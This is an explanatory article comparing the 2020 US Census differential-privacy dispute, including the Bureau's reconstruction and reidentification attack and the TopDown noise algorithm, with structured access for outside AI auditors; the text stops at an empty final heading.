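# What the census privacy controversy teaches about structured access for AI auditors

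## What was the census privacy dispute, and what do AI auditors ask for?

Every ten years the US Census Bureau counts the country's residents and publishes tables about them. The Bureau is not allowed to reveal any person's answers, so it alters or trims the tables before publishing them. For the 2020 census, it added random noise to most of its counts. In the census privacy dispute, data users, state governments and politicians objected to the amount of noise and to how the Bureau had settled on it. Outside auditors of artificial intelligence are in a similar position to the data users. They want answers that depend on models, training data and user records, which companies will not share with them.

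### What the census publishes, and for whom

The shortest census product is a list of the fifty state populations, which determine how many seats each state gets in the House of Representatives. A second file, made for redistricting, gives race, Hispanic origin and voting-age population for every area down to the census block, the smallest unit the Bureau uses. Some blocks hold fewer than ten people. Further files add single years of age, household type, home ownership and hundreds of detailed ethnic groups. Block groups, tracts (with a median of about 3,775 residents) and counties lie between the block and the state, according to the National Academies' *Assessing the 2020 Census* (2023), an expert panel's review of the count. Many borders of towns, school districts and American Indian reservations do not line up with these units.

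State legislatures use the block counts to draw electoral districts. *Understanding Differential Privacy and Its Impact on 2020 Census Data*, a Campaign Legal Center brief by Ford and Danahy (2021), explains that lawyers use the same counts to challenge those districts under voting-rights law. Villages and small reservations depend on the census more than cities do, because the Census Bureau's yearly survey samples too few of their residents to describe them. The Bureau's *Uses of Decennial Census Programs Data in Federal Funds Distribution* lists 353 federal programs that used data from the census and related programs to distribute more than $2.8 trillion in fiscal 2021. That total includes programs that used the data only "in part", so it does not measure how much funding would change if a town's count were off by thirty people.

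The census promises people confidentiality, and federal law makes that promise binding. Section 9 of Title 13, the part of the federal code that governs the census, is *Information as confidential; exception* (U.S. Code, 2024). It lets officials use the answers only for statistics, bars them from publishing anything that would let a reader identify a particular person's or firm's data, and allows only sworn staff to examine individual reports. According to the Census Bureau's *Title 13, U.S. Code*, staff swear the oath for life and can face five years in prison and a $250,000 fine for breaking it. Some outside researchers also work with confidential records in research data centers, after passing a background check and accepting the same duty and penalties.

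The statute does not define "identify". The word could mean attaching a name and address to a record, learning a known person's age or race, or even learning something about a group, such as that everyone in a certain block is white. The National Academies panel notes that the Bureau came to read the word broadly. A table that lets nobody put a name to a row is safe under the narrow reading, but it fails under the broad one if someone can use it to work out a particular family's race.

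### The dispute in outline

For the 1990, 2000 and 2010 censuses, the Census Bureau protected privacy mainly by swapping, exchanging the records of similar households between areas before tabulation. In December 2018, after its staff had simulated an attack on its 2010 tables, it announced that the 2020 census would use noise governed by differential privacy, a mathematical standard. From autumn 2019 it released trial files that applied the new method to 2010 data, so that users could compare the results with the existing tables. Users found errors, especially for small places and small ethnic groups, and the Bureau reduced the noise several times. Alabama sued in 2021. The redistricting file came out that August, but the next detailed file did not appear until May 2023. Its 2010 counterpart had come out in the summer of 2011, and the National Academies panel attributed the delay mainly to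 the Bureau's late change of method. On 4 June 2026, the Commerce Department's *Disclosure Avoidance for Statistical Products* (2026) banned noise from all the Bureau's new statistical products. Under the Bureau's interpretation in *Understanding the New Disclosure Avoidance Policy* (2026), the ban also covers swapping. Many data experts fear that the Bureau will now publish less about small areas and small populations, according to Michigan Public's *A Trump push to cut 'statistical noise' could mean less data* (2026).

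### Noise and the privacy budget

Ford and Danahy illustrate differential privacy with a block of twenty residents, one of whom is Filipino American. If the Bureau publishes the true count of 1, anyone who knows the block may be able to identify that person.

Suppose that the Bureau instead adds a random whole number to the count. The number is 0 one time in three, +1 or -1 one time in six each, +2 or -2 one time in twelve each, and so on, with the chance halving at every step. (The Bureau used different odds, but these keep the arithmetic easy.) The printed table now shows 3. If the Filipino American resident is in the data, the true count is 1 and the noise was +2, which happens one time in twelve. If that person is not in the data, the true count is 0 and the noise was +3, which happens one time in twenty-four. So a printed 3 is twice as likely with the person as without. Any other printed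 number would also be twice as likely in one case as in the other, so the table gives a reader some evidence about whether the resident is in the data but can't settle it.

The privacy budget, written ε (epsilon), sets that factor. In the example, ε is about 0.7, the natural logarithm of 2. At an ε of 3, the factor rises to about 20, and the same type of noise would leave the true count unchanged nine times in ten. A larger ε therefore means less noise, more accurate tables and weaker protection.

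The word "budget" fits because privacy losses add up. If the Bureau had printed two separately noised versions of the same count, a reader could have combined them, and the worst-case factor would have been four, with an ε of about 1.4. The Bureau has to divide its total ε among tables and among levels of geography, from the nation down to the block, so making one more accurate leaves less for the others. For the redistricting tables about people, the National Academies panel records a total ε of 4 in the trial file of October 2019 and 17 in the final file of August 2021. Somebody has to choose these totals, because the mathematics relates accuracy to lost privacy but doesn't determine how much loss to accept.

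### What AI auditors want to question

An AI audit is a structured evaluation that checks a model, and the methods behind it, against set criteria in order to find risks. This is roughly the definition in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024). External auditors are people or bodies outside the developer who carry out such evaluations or check the developer's claims. They include specialist organisations such as Apollo Research, university researchers, and government bodies such as the UK AI Security Institute. Sources differ on who counts as an external auditor. *Secure Third Party Access to Frontier AI* (2026), from the British defence and security think tank RUSI, covers evaluation companies and independent researchers but not regulators. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes a profession of private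 auditors, some for profit and some not, who would examine a whole company, including its governance records and staff.

Auditors may want to question four things:

- **The model's outputs.** The auditor sends prompts and studies the replies.
- **The model's internals.** These include its weights (the numbers, learned in training, that determine how it turns an input into an output), its activations (the values it computes along the way for a particular input) and its gradients (which show how a small change in each weight would change the result).
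- **The training data.** An auditor might look there for bias, for private or copyrighted material, or for the very test questions on which the model later scored well.
- **Records of use.** Brundage and colleagues count addiction to AI and the facilitation of self-harm among the risks an audit should cover. Test prompts can show that a model is capable of a harmful reply, but how often real people receive one is a question for the logs.

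Developers commonly let auditors send prompts, but they have reasons to refuse copies of other material, such as model weights and user records. Anyone who has a model's weights can run it without the developer's controls, retrain it to remove its safety training, and pass it on, and the developer cannot take it back. Outside access can also put trade secrets at risk, according to *AI System Access for Researchers and Other Third Parties*, a report from NTIA, a US government agency. Developers have a different reason to withhold user records, because the conversations contain details of other people's private lives.

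### Structured access

Structured access lets outsiders use or study an AI system through a controlled interface instead of giving them a copy. *Structured Access* (Shevlane, 2022) gave the fullest early account of the term, focusing more on ordinary users than on auditors. AI researchers were then debating which models and code to publish. Shevlane thought this was the wrong question because a model is both information that people can copy and a tool that they can use without holding a copy. An early case was GPT-3, a language model that OpenAI kept on its own servers. Approved customers reached it through a web page and an application programming interface (API), which lets one program send requests to another. OpenAI could set rules, watch for breaches and withdraw access.

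Partial publication gives no such control. Shevlane's example is DialoGPT, a chatbot whose makers at Microsoft worried about offensive replies. They published the model but held back the last piece of code it needed to produce text. Anyone who found a substitute for that code online could use the chatbot without restriction.

The same chapter briefly discusses outside scrutiny. A researcher could send the developer a program that analyses the model's internals, and the developer could run it and return only the results. Shevlane also considers the objection that structured access concentrates power in the developer, who decides what everyone else may do. He replies that governments or independent bodies could set the terms and require a minimum of access for outside researchers, but without such rules, whoever runs the servers still decides how much access to give.

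In *Structured Access for Third-Party Research on Frontier AI Models*, Bucknall and Trager (2023) reviewed published papers and interviewed AI researchers to find the least access that safety researchers need. They sorted these needs into five groups: sampling outputs, fine-tuning (further training of a finished model), inspecting internals, modifying internals, and background information such as training data. They then proposed a "research API" that would show the probabilities behind each output, allow fine-tuning, keep old model versions available so that others could repeat experiments, and offer related models of different sizes. It would also give trusted researchers information about the training data, though Bucknall and Trager expected legal barriers to sharing this. A board independent of the company's own research might decide who gets access.

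Their interviewees disagreed about how much such an interface could do. One thought that researchers could map which parts of a model do what without seeing the underlying numbers. Another answered that any such tool would reveal much of the model's design.

Practice has moved more slowly than the proposals. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) reports that external evaluators still often can only send prompts and read replies, and have days instead of weeks to work. Apollo Research and the UK institute had less than a week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI calls for "appropriate" access but doesn't specify what that means in practice. Brundage and colleagues write that when developers do give access to non-public material, they usually do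 so under one-off contracts whose terms the public seldom sees.

### Black, grey and white boxes

Auditors describe their access to a model with three terms from software testing. With black-box access, they can send inputs and see outputs, sometimes including the reasoning the model writes out before its answer. Grey-box access adds a limited view of the internals, such as activations or log-probabilities (scores for how likely the model was to choose each possible next word). White-box access is full access to the weights, activations and gradients, along with the ability to fine-tune the model.

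Grey-box access includes a wide range of arrangements. Casper and colleagues place "de facto white-box" access at the end closest to white-box. An auditor with this access can run any analysis on the model through an interface but cannot copy the weights. This is about the most that structured access can allow while the developer keeps the only copy. They also mention secure research environments, where approved people work on confidential material under controlled conditions and only checked results leave.

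Two of the auditors' four interests, training data and records of use, fit into none of the boxes because they are not parts of the model. An auditor could have all of the model's weights and still lack both. Casper and colleagues use the term "outside-the-box" access for training data, documentation and details of deployment. Of everything an AI company holds, training data and records of use are also the most similar to the Census Bureau's data, since they too contain facts about large numbers of people.

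| Part | Census | AI audits |
|---|---|---|
| Custodian | Census Bureau | The developer |
| Confidential material | Individual answers from people and households | Model internals, training data, user records |
| Outside users | States, local governments, litigants, researchers | Evaluation organisations, academics, government institutes |
| Interface | Published tables; research data centers for sworn researchers | An API; for some auditors, deeper tools or a secure research environment |
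| Whoever sets the tradeoff | Census Bureau, and since June 2026 the Commerce Department | Mostly the developer, one contract at a time |

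## Why did the Census Bureau decide its old protections had failed?

The Census Bureau gave up swapping after its staff used the published 2010 tables to rebuild records about individual residents, linked many of those records to names, and checked the results against the confidential answers. Critics replied that guessing would have worked about as well.

### How swapping worked

Before it tabulated the 2010 census, the Bureau looked for households that stood out from their neighbours. It swapped their location codes with those of similar households elsewhere, so that each appeared in the tables for the other's block. The paired households had to match on certain characteristics, including the number of people and the number of adults, so every block kept its true counts of both while other details changed. PRB's *Disclosure Avoidance in the 2020 Census* gives an example from Liberty Island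 in New York, where the Bureau swapped the data of a white married couple with those of an Asian household.

A reader who spotted an unusual household in a table could not be sure it really lived there, and the Bureau did not say how unsure the reader should be. According to the U.S. Census Bureau's fact sheet *Comparing Differential Privacy With Older Disclosure Avoidance Methods* (2021), the swapping rate and the rules for pairing households were "confidential by design". Muralidhar and Domingo-Ferrer (2023), in *Database Reconstruction Is Not So Easy and Is Different from Reidentification*, point out that the Bureau did release an upper limit for the rate.

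The Bureau considered swapping sufficient for tables but not for individual records. The sample of 2010 records it published for researchers included only one record in ten and named no area with fewer than 100,000 people. Yet it published tables for single blocks from the same swapped file with no further protection, assuming that adding people up hides them. The Bureau's policy committee already had doubts when it approved the 2010 tables, remarking that "the problem of block population size and disclosure avoidance is real" (quoted in Abowd and Hawes, 2022, *Confidentiality Protection in the 2020 US Census of Population and Housing*).

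### Why accurate tables give records away

Suppose a block has three residents. The published tables give their mean age as 44 and their median age as 30, and they show one resident aged 22 to 24 and one aged 80 to 84. The mean implies that the three ages add up to 132. The middle resident is 30, so the other two ages add up to 102. If the youngest were 23 or 24, the oldest would be 79 or 78, which is too young for the 80-to-84 group. So the residents must be 22, 30 and 80.

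Without the two age groups, 31 combinations would fit, from a newborn with a 102-year-old to a 30-year-old with a 72-year-old. Each additional table rules out more combinations. For 2010, the Bureau published more than 150 billion statistics about 308.7 million people, or nearly 500 per person, although many were zeros or could be derived from other tables.

Rounding or blurring the numbers a little doesn't prevent this. In 2003, the computer scientists Irit Dinur and Kobbi Nissim proved that anyone who receives too many sufficiently accurate answers about a database can rebuild most of it. In their proof, the database is a column of n zeros and ones, one for each person. An outsider can ask how many people in any group have a one, and each answer is off by at most B.

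Suppose first that an outsider can ask about every possible group, and that each answer is wrong by at most B. Any column that fits all the answers to within B then differs from the true one in at most 4B places. One of the possible groups is the people whom this candidate column marks 1 but who are really 0. The true count for this group is zero, and the candidate's count is the size of the group. Both counts are within B of the same published answer, so the group has at most 2B members. The same argument applies to people whom the candidate marks 0 but who are really 1, so there are at most 4B errors in total. With 1,000 people and answers that are wrong by up to 10, the outsider gets at least 960 people right.

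Nobody could ask about every group, since 1,000 people form 2¹⁰⁰⁰ of them. But Dinur and Nissim also showed that far fewer questions are enough if the errors are much smaller than the square root of n, the number of people in the database. The number of questions needed grows only as a power of n, and an ordinary optimisation method then recovers nearly the whole column with high probability. For a database of a million people, the errors would have to be much smaller than 1,000.

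John Abowd, then the Bureau's chief scientist, called this theorem "the death knell" for detailed public tables as agencies had traditionally prepared them. Muralidhar and Domingo-Ferrer accept the proof but not that conclusion. They note that the theorem applies to agencies that compute true answers and then blur them. If an agency alters the records first, as in swapping, and makes every table from those altered records, an attacker can at best rebuild the altered records. The Bureau's researchers agree that they could only rebuild the swapped file, so they could not determine from the theorem alone whether the old protection had failed. They also had to find out how much the swapped file would reveal.

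### The simulated attack on the 2010 census

Bureau staff carried out the first version of the attack between 2016 and 2018. For several years, outsiders knew it mainly from slides and, from 2021, from Abowd's declarations in court. The full account is by Abowd, Adams and colleagues (2023), in *A Simulated Reconstruction and Reidentification Attack on the 2010 U.S. Census*, who have since revised it for publication in the *Harvard Data Science Review*. In the revised version, the attack has five steps:

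1. The team took 34 of the 180 published sets of tables, 18 of them for blocks and 16 for tracts. These tables count people by sex, age, race and Hispanic origin.
2. They treated every published count as an equation about unknown individual records, and used optimisation software to find a set of records that satisfied all the equations. This gave them 308,745,538 records, one per resident. Each had a block, sex, age, race and Hispanic origin, but no name.
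3. They compared these records with the confidential file as it stood before swapping. On all five items, 46.6% matched. When ages only had to fall in the same one of 38 age groups, 91.9% matched.
4. They looked for names in data that the Bureau had bought from four commercial vendors around 2010. These data held 286.7 million usable records with names, addresses, sexes and birth dates. Where the block, sex and age agreed, the team attached the rebuilt race and Hispanic origin to the name. They made 166.1 million such links.
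5. They checked the links against the confidential file, and 68.5 million of them (41.2%) were correct in every respect.

Only 37% of the commercial records agreed with the census on who lived in which block and on that person's sex and age group. The team therefore repeated the last two steps with the census's own list of each resident's block, sex and age, as a stand-in for an excellent outside database. This time they made 267.8 million links, and 77.9% were correct.

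The figures have changed since the Bureau first released them. In the table, every share "of the population" is a share of all 308.7 million residents. Abowd and colleagues divide by the number of usable records, so their percentages are slightly higher.

| Result | Released 2019–2021 | Revised paper |
|---|---|---|
| Rebuilt records that match the confidential file, exact age | 46.5% | 46.6% |
| The same, with a looser match on age | 71.0% (within one year) | 91.9% (same age group) |
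| Links to commercial data, as a share of the population | 45% | 54% |
| Share of those links that were correct | 38% | 41% |
| Correct links, as a share of the population | 17% | 22% |
| Correct links with census-quality outside data, as a share of the population | 58% | 68% |

An outsider could not have carried out the fifth step, because it requires the confidential file. The National Academies panel records that Ron Jarmin, the Bureau's deputy director, conceded this in February 2019 and called the accuracy of the rebuilt data "limited". By then the Bureau had already announced its new method. The panel, which reported in 2023, could not see the full paper and said it could not properly assess the experiment without it.

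### Would guessing have done as well?

Ruggles and Van Riper (2021), in *The Role of Chance in the Census Bureau Database Reconstruction Experiment*, objected that the Bureau had no control group. A rebuilt record of a 34-year-old woman will match somebody on most large blocks, even if the record is invented. To find out how often this happens, they created 10,000 artificial blocks with realistic sizes and ages, drew 10,000 random combinations of age and sex, and looked for each combination in each block. They found a match 52.6% of the time. Because American blocks are so segregated, assigning everyone the block's most common race and ethnicity is right in 77.8% of cases. Multiplying the two rates gives 40.9%, not far below the 46.5% the Bureau reported for its rebuilt records.

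Abowd and colleagues reply that this simulation counts matches too generously. If a block has one 34-year-old woman, ten invented records for 34-year-old women would all count as matches in the simulation. The Bureau's procedure removes a real person from the list once a record has matched her, so only one of the ten would count.

Chance explains much less in very small blocks. In blocks with fewer than ten people, the Bureau's early version matched just over 20% of records on everything including exact age, while random draws of age and sex alone matched 2.6%. Ruggles and Van Riper explained the 20% by noting that the main block tables give ages in five-year groups, so a random guess within a group is right one time in five. But this explanation assumes that the attacker already has everything except the exact age, and they also say that anyone can rearrange the main table into individual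 records with "near-perfect accuracy". So the two sides agree that the tables revealed the block, sex, rough age and race in the swapped records.

The argument about chance is stronger for the links with names. An attacker who starts with someone's name, address, sex and birth date can learn only that person's race and Hispanic origin from these tables. In *A Note on the Misinterpretation of the US Census Re-identification Attack*, Francis (2022) tried guessing the most common race in the block and called this a "non-attack", because people use census data to draw such inferences. Abowd and colleagues later added the same test to their own study. With the commercial data, guessing the most common race was right for 45.9% of links and the reconstruction attack for 41.2%. With census-quality data, the attack was barely ahead, at 77.9% against 76.6%. The critics were therefore right that national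 totals such as "17% of the population" show very little about how much the tables leaked.

Abowd and colleagues argue that the totals mix two kinds of inference. In Lincoln County, West Virginia, 96.7% of residents reported in 2020 that they were white, so a guess that a particular resident is white will probably be right, whether or not she answered the census. In their view, a breach occurs only when her own answers made the guess possible. They therefore looked at people whose race or ethnicity differed from the most common one in their block. They narrowed this group to people who were the only person of their sex and age group in the block, and who lived in blocks where only one set of records fits the tables. The attack was right about 95% of the time for these people, compared with about 3% for guessing the most common race and about 20% for guessing in proportion to the block's racial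 mix.

This is the Bureau's best evidence, and it shows that the tables leaked individual answers. But the 95% applies to fewer people than it might seem. With census-quality outside data, the attack found a link for only 2.4 million of the 3.4 million people in the group. It would have linked all of them in the unswapped file, so swapping shielded more than a quarter of the people most at risk. With the commercial data, the attack correctly labelled about 560,000 people, or 0.2% of the population. That success rate covers only commercial records that the Bureau already knew had the right person in the right block. A real attacker would also have had the wrong records, with no easy way to tell them from the right ones.

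### Rebuilding a record and identifying a person

If many different sets of records fit the same tables, an attacker can't know which set is real. In *A Re-examination of the Census Bureau Reconstruction and Reidentification Attack*, Muralidhar (2022) argued that the number of possible sets is "practically infinite", that each attaches different identities to the records, and that the Bureau had looked at only one.

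Abowd and colleagues answered by calculating how much any two solutions could differ. In 70% of inhabited blocks, they cannot differ at all when ages are given in the 38 groups. This refutes Muralidhar's objection for the 97 million people who live in those blocks, which are mostly small, with about 22 residents on average. Nationwide, at most 20.1% of the records could differ between any two solutions. The calculation uses only public tables, and the Bureau has published the code, so anyone can repeat it.

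One of these blocks, in Jefferson County, Alabama, had sixteen residents, twelve Black and four white. Only one set of sixteen records fits its tables. That set includes just one man aged 67 to 69, who is white and non-Hispanic, so a neighbour who knew his name, sex and age could look up his race. The neighbour would know exactly what the swapped file contained, but could not rule out that the Bureau had swapped this man's household with one from another block. In blocks with fewer than ten people, 26% of the records in the swapped file had no match in the original.

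Muralidhar and Domingo-Ferrer also argue that a correct record does not identify anyone until somebody ties it to one person. They imagine a block with ten residents, all white, non-Hispanic men aged 44. An attacker could rebuild all ten records perfectly and attach the right race to all ten names, which the Bureau's method would count as complete success, but nobody could tell which record belonged to which man. If the records also gave each man's relationship to the head of his household, and all ten relationships were different, the attacker would have a one-in-ten chance of assigning the right one to a particular man. If instead the men all had different races or ethnicities, and the outside data listed these, the attacker could match every record to a name. The similarity between neighbours that makes their records easier to rebuild therefore also makes them harder to identify.

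Matching a record is easy to confuse with identifying a person. *Equitable differential privacy*, an article that covers the census as a case study, says the Bureau had "re-identified" the people in the 46.48% of records that matched the confidential file, although no names were involved at that stage. The Bureau later focused on people who are unique in their block, which largely meets the objection, since a unique record can belong to only one resident. In doing so, the Bureau gave up the claim to have identified a large part of the population.

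Cynthia Dwork, one of the inventors of differential privacy, and colleagues took another approach to uncertainty in a 2023 paper with Travis Dick as first author, which Penn Engineering describes in *U.S. Census data vulnerable to attack without enhanced privacy measures*. They ran a randomised reconstruction many times and counted how often each record appeared. A record that appears in nearly every run is probably real, and one that appears in a tenth of the runs is doubtful. An attacker can use these counts to rank the records and concentrate on the top of the list, without seeing the confidential file. Abowd and Sallie Keller, his successor as chief scientist, welcomed the result in a commentary, *Database Reconstruction Does Compromise Confidentiality*.

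Ranking weakens the argument that an outsider could never know which records to trust. But ranking doesn't supply names, and a record can rank highly because several neighbours share the same characteristics, in which case it doesn't single out any of them.

### Could the Bureau have kept swapping?

A leak in the 2010 tables did not by itself rule out a stronger form of swapping. Muralidhar and Domingo-Ferrer complain that the Bureau compared the methods unfairly. In 2010, swapping had to keep the total and adult population of every block exact, while the noise-based replacement had to keep only state populations exact. They think exact counts for tiny areas expose people more than the choice of method does. *A refreshment stirred not shaken* (Bailie, Gong and Meng, 2026) also narrows the gap between the methods by analysing a form of swapping within the framework of differential privacy,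 which the Bureau had presented as the alternative to swapping.

The Bureau tested stronger swapping on the 2010 data. One version moved half of all housing units and slightly changed the sizes of many households. The Bureau reported in a fact sheet that even very high swapping rates had "essentially no impact" on identification. Ruggles and Van Riper saw this as a sign that most of the matches had been luck, since swapping half of the housing units had hardly changed them.

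The revised paper, by contrast, shows that heavy swapping did help, though much less than the 2020 method. Among the people most at risk, the attack was right about 98% of the time after the Bureau had swapped 5% of housing units, and about 77% of the time after it had swapped half. The 2020 method brought the figure down to about 22%, close to guessing in proportion to the block's racial mix. The heavily swapped tables were also far less accurate than the 2020 ones on most measures. The Bureau also considered withholding small counts, as it had done in 1980, but under the old rules it would have had to suppress up to 87.7% of the block-level redistricting tables.

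These tests are good evidence against the versions of swapping the Bureau tried, but they don't rule out every other design. Muralidhar and Domingo-Ferrer (2023) still call the older techniques "a viable option" in *A Rejoinder to Garfinkel (2023)*.

### How much harm is enough?

The remaining disagreement is largely about what counts as a failure. *It's None of Their Damn Business*, a history of census confidentiality, reports no documented case in which an outsider revealed an identified person's answers from census data. It judges the old protections by whether they stopped people from attaching names to answers, and finds that they worked "extremely well". The Bureau judges them by whether an attacker could learn something about a person that would have stayed hidden if that person had not answered. By this standard, the old protections failed for some people even if nobody carried out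 the attack. The statute does not define "identify", so it can be read either way.

The two sides also disagree about how much the information matters. Ruggles and Van Riper note that outsiders can often find a person's age, race or home ownership in voter lists and property records, and they doubt that anyone would make the effort to rebuild census records. Abowd and colleagues answer that race was only their test case. Other 2010 tables covered household relationships, and the same approach might reveal that a couple is of the same sex, that a child is adopted, or that more people live in a flat than the lease allows. That would be a more serious leak, but their experiment did not try to rebuild households.

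## How does a privacy budget become a published count?

The Census Bureau's privacy budget for 2020 determined how much noise each count received, from the nation down to the block. After adding the noise, the Bureau adjusted the counts to make them whole, non-negative and consistent with one another. Only the noise protects respondents, but both steps change the published numbers.

### The formal definition

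Differential privacy is a property of a method for publishing statistics, so nobody can tell from a finished table whether it is differentially private. Let x be the confidential database and M the method. M includes random noise, so running it twice on the same database can give different results. It satisfies ε-differential privacy if

P[M(x) ∈ E] ≤ e^ε × P[M(x′) ∈ E]

for every pair of neighbouring databases, x and x′, and every set E of possible results. P[M(x) ∈ E] is the probability that the method, run on x, gives a result in E. One such set is "the table shows more than two Filipino Americans in this block". The number e is about 2.718. For the 2020 census, two databases are neighbours if they differ in a single person's record. Since x and x′ can trade places, neither probability can be more than e^ε times the other.

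The condition applies to every pair of neighbouring datasets, so the same limit covers even the most unusual resident of the smallest block, whatever an attacker already knows. The condition still allows conclusions that don't depend on any one record, such as the guess that a resident of an almost entirely white county is white.

The rule that budgets add up is called composition. For two releases with independent noise, the limits multiply: e^ε₁ × e^ε₂ = e^(ε₁+ε₂). A person lives in only one block, so noisy counts for other blocks don't use up that person's budget. But the same person appears in the counts for a block group, a tract, a county, a state and the nation, and the losses from those levels add up.

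Post-processing the noisy results, such as by rounding, averaging or rearranging them, doesn't increase ε as long as it doesn't use the confidential data again.

### Why the Bureau counted in ρ

In its first trial files, the Bureau used noise like that in the Filipino American example, where the probability of adding a given number shrinks by a constant factor with each step away from zero. It then switched to discrete Gaussian noise, which follows a bell curve restricted to whole numbers. The probability of adding k is proportional to exp(−k²/2σ²), where σ is, for practical purposes, the standard deviation. Very large errors are rarer with this noise than with the earlier kind. *The 2020 Census Disclosure Avoidance System TopDown Algorithm* (Abowd, Ashmead and colleagues, 2022), the Bureau's technical account of the method, reports that discrete Gaussian noise gave substantially more accurate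 tables.

Gaussian noise doesn't satisfy the definition for any finite ε. Suppose a true count is either 0 or 1. A noisy count of k is then exp((2k − 1)/2σ²) times as likely if the truth is 1, and this factor has no upper limit as k grows. Very large values of k almost never occur, so a weaker version of the definition adds a small allowance, δ (delta), to the right-hand side:

P[M(x) ∈ E] ≤ e^ε × P[M(x′) ∈ E] + δ

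The Bureau reported its budgets at a δ of 10⁻¹⁰, or one in ten billion. Other choices of δ would have given other values of ε for exactly the same noise. For its own accounts it therefore used a variant called zero-concentrated differential privacy, whose budget is ρ (rho). The variant requires that, for neighbouring databases and every number α above 1,

D_α(M(x) ‖ M(x′)) ≤ ρα

D_α is the Rényi divergence, a measure of how far apart two probability distributions are. It equals the logarithm of a sum, divided by α − 1. The sum has one term for each possible result r, which is the α-th power of its probability under x times the (1 − α)-th power of its probability under x′. A higher α gives more weight to results that are much more likely under x than under x′. The condition therefore allows results that reveal a lot about one record but limits how often they occur.

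Replacing one record takes a person out of one cell of a table and puts a person into another, so at most two counts change, each by one. For Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ, this gives ρ = 1/σ². A table with a ρ of 0.1 gets noise with a standard deviation of about 3.2, and halving the noise takes four times the budget. Values of ρ add up across tables, as values of ε do.

A simple formula by the computer scientists Mark Bun and Thomas Steinke converts ρ back to ε:

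ε = ρ + 2√(ρ × ln(1/δ))

For the Bureau's final tables about people, the conversion formula gives an ε of 17.90, but the official figure is 17.14. Abowd and Ashmead write that the Bureau deliberately avoided the tightest available conversion. But Terada, Ito and colleagues (2026), in *Reporting Differential Privacy Guarantees via Operationally Equivalent ε*, checked the Bureau's public code and found that it used a tighter formula than the one Abowd and Ashmead describe. That tighter formula reproduces 17.14.

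| Redistricting file | ρ | ε at δ = 10⁻¹⁰ |
|---|---|---|
| Persons | 2.56 | 17.14 |
| Housing units | 0.07 | 2.47 |
| Both, adding the two values of ε | | 19.61 |
| Both, adding the two values of ρ first | 2.63 | 17.44 |

The Bureau announced an ε of 19.61 in a June 2021 press release, after its policy committee had settled the final budget. As Terada and colleagues point out, this is the sum of two rounded figures, and 17.44 describes the same noise more accurately. Adding the two values of ε also doubles δ.

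### From the confidential file to noisy counts

The Bureau's method, called the TopDown algorithm, begins by sorting people into cells by type of living quarters (eight types), voting age (two groups), Hispanic origin (two) and race (63 combinations). This makes 2,016 cells for each area. There are 5.9 million blocks where somebody might live, so the block level alone has nearly 12 billion cells, most of them empty.

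Housing units go into a separate table that shows only whether they are occupied. The Bureau kept data on people and housing units separate because changing one household can change the records of everyone in it, so tables that link the two need more noise. The National Academies panel found that, as a result, some blocks in the data had residents but no occupied housing units.

Next, the Bureau divided the budget among levels of geography, then divided each level's share among eleven overlapping tables, which range from the total population to all 2,016 cells. The last column below follows from the published shares and the rule σ² = 1/ρ.

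| Level | Share of the persons budget | Share of the housing budget | Standard deviation of the noise in total population |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nation | 3% | 0.5% | none (exact) |
| State | 35% | 0.5% | 1.1 (for parts of states) |
| County | 11% | 9% | 2.2 |
| Tract | 17% | 36% | 2.5 |
| Block group | 31% | 43% | 1.8 |
| Block | 4% | 12% | 89 |

States received a large share of the budget even though the Bureau published their populations without noise. The Bureau used nearly all of this share to measure how many people in a state lived in American Indian, Alaska Native or Native Hawaiian areas and how many lived elsewhere. These two totals took about a third of the entire persons budget. The Bureau also regrouped blocks internally to assemble towns from fewer noisy pieces. The "block groups" in the table are these custom groups.

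At block level, 96% of the budget went to the table with 2,016 cells. Each cell received noise with a standard deviation of about 3.2, and the separate measurement of the block's total population was almost useless. In the April 2021 trial file, blocks had received half of the persons budget. The total budget then more than doubled, but the ρ for blocks fell from about 0.53 to 0.10. The smaller block budget mainly protects people's exact location, because someone who already knows a person's block group has to rely on the block-level counts to find the block.

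Abowd and colleagues show that totals for large areas would be much less accurate if the Bureau added noise only to blocks and summed them. In their example, a ρ of one half would allow noise with a variance of 1 in each block's population. The national total would then contain the noise of 5.9 million blocks and have a standard deviation of about 2,400. If the Bureau instead divided the same budget equally among six geographic levels, the variance would be 6 at every level, and the national total would have a standard deviation of about 2.4. Only blocks and very small block groups would have less accurate measurements than they would with noise added to blocks alone.

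### The counts without noise

The Bureau exempted three kinds of counts, which it called invariants:

- the total population of each state, the District of Columbia and Puerto Rico;
- the number of housing units in each block, though not how many were occupied;
- the number and type of occupied group quarters in each block, such as prisons, nursing homes and student dormitories, though not how many people lived there.

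The Bureau exempted state populations because they are used to divide House seats, and counts of buildings because it already shares them with local governments, which help keep its address list up to date. According to the National Academies, in September 2017 the Bureau still planned to keep the total and voting-age populations of every block exact, as in 2010. In December 2018 it proposed dropping this plan, and in November 2020 it settled the list of invariants.

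Formally, publishing an exact count has an infinite privacy loss. The Bureau left the invariants, which are the counts it published exactly, out of its privacy-loss totals, so the published ε and ρ only limit what someone can learn beyond what the invariants reveal.

### From noisy counts to whole people

The Bureau's existing tabulation software needed a file with one record for each person and each housing unit. Such a file cannot represent a negative count, so the Bureau had to turn the noisy counts into whole, non-negative numbers that agreed with one another.

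TopDown starts with the nation. It finds the non-negative numbers that satisfy the invariants and have the smallest sum of squared differences from the noisy counts, giving more weight to counts with less noise. It then rounds each number up or down while keeping the required sums. Once the national table is final, TopDown does the same for the states, whose tables must add up to the national one, and continues down to the blocks.

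Take one block with three groups of residents. The true counts are 40, 3 and 0, and the noise happens to be −2, −5 and +4, which is a plausible draw for the Bureau's block-level cells. The noisy counts are 38, −2 and 4. Suppose that an earlier step has already fixed the total at 43. (In TopDown, the fixed sums at this level run across neighbouring blocks, but the arithmetic is the same.)

The noisy counts add up to 40, so the algorithm has to add three people. If negative numbers were allowed, the closest solution would add one to each group, giving 39, −1 and 5. Since they aren't, the second group becomes 0, and the other two must add up to 43. Their noisy counts add up to 42, so each gains half a person:

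| | Group A | Group B | Group C | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True count | 40 | 3 | 0 | 43 |
| Noisy count | 38 | −2 | 4 | 40 |
| Closest non-negative solution | 38.5 | 0 | 4.5 | 43 |
| After rounding | 39 or 38 | 0 | 4 or 5 | 43 |

A group of three people has disappeared, and an empty group has gained four or five. The total is still correct.

### Noise and bias

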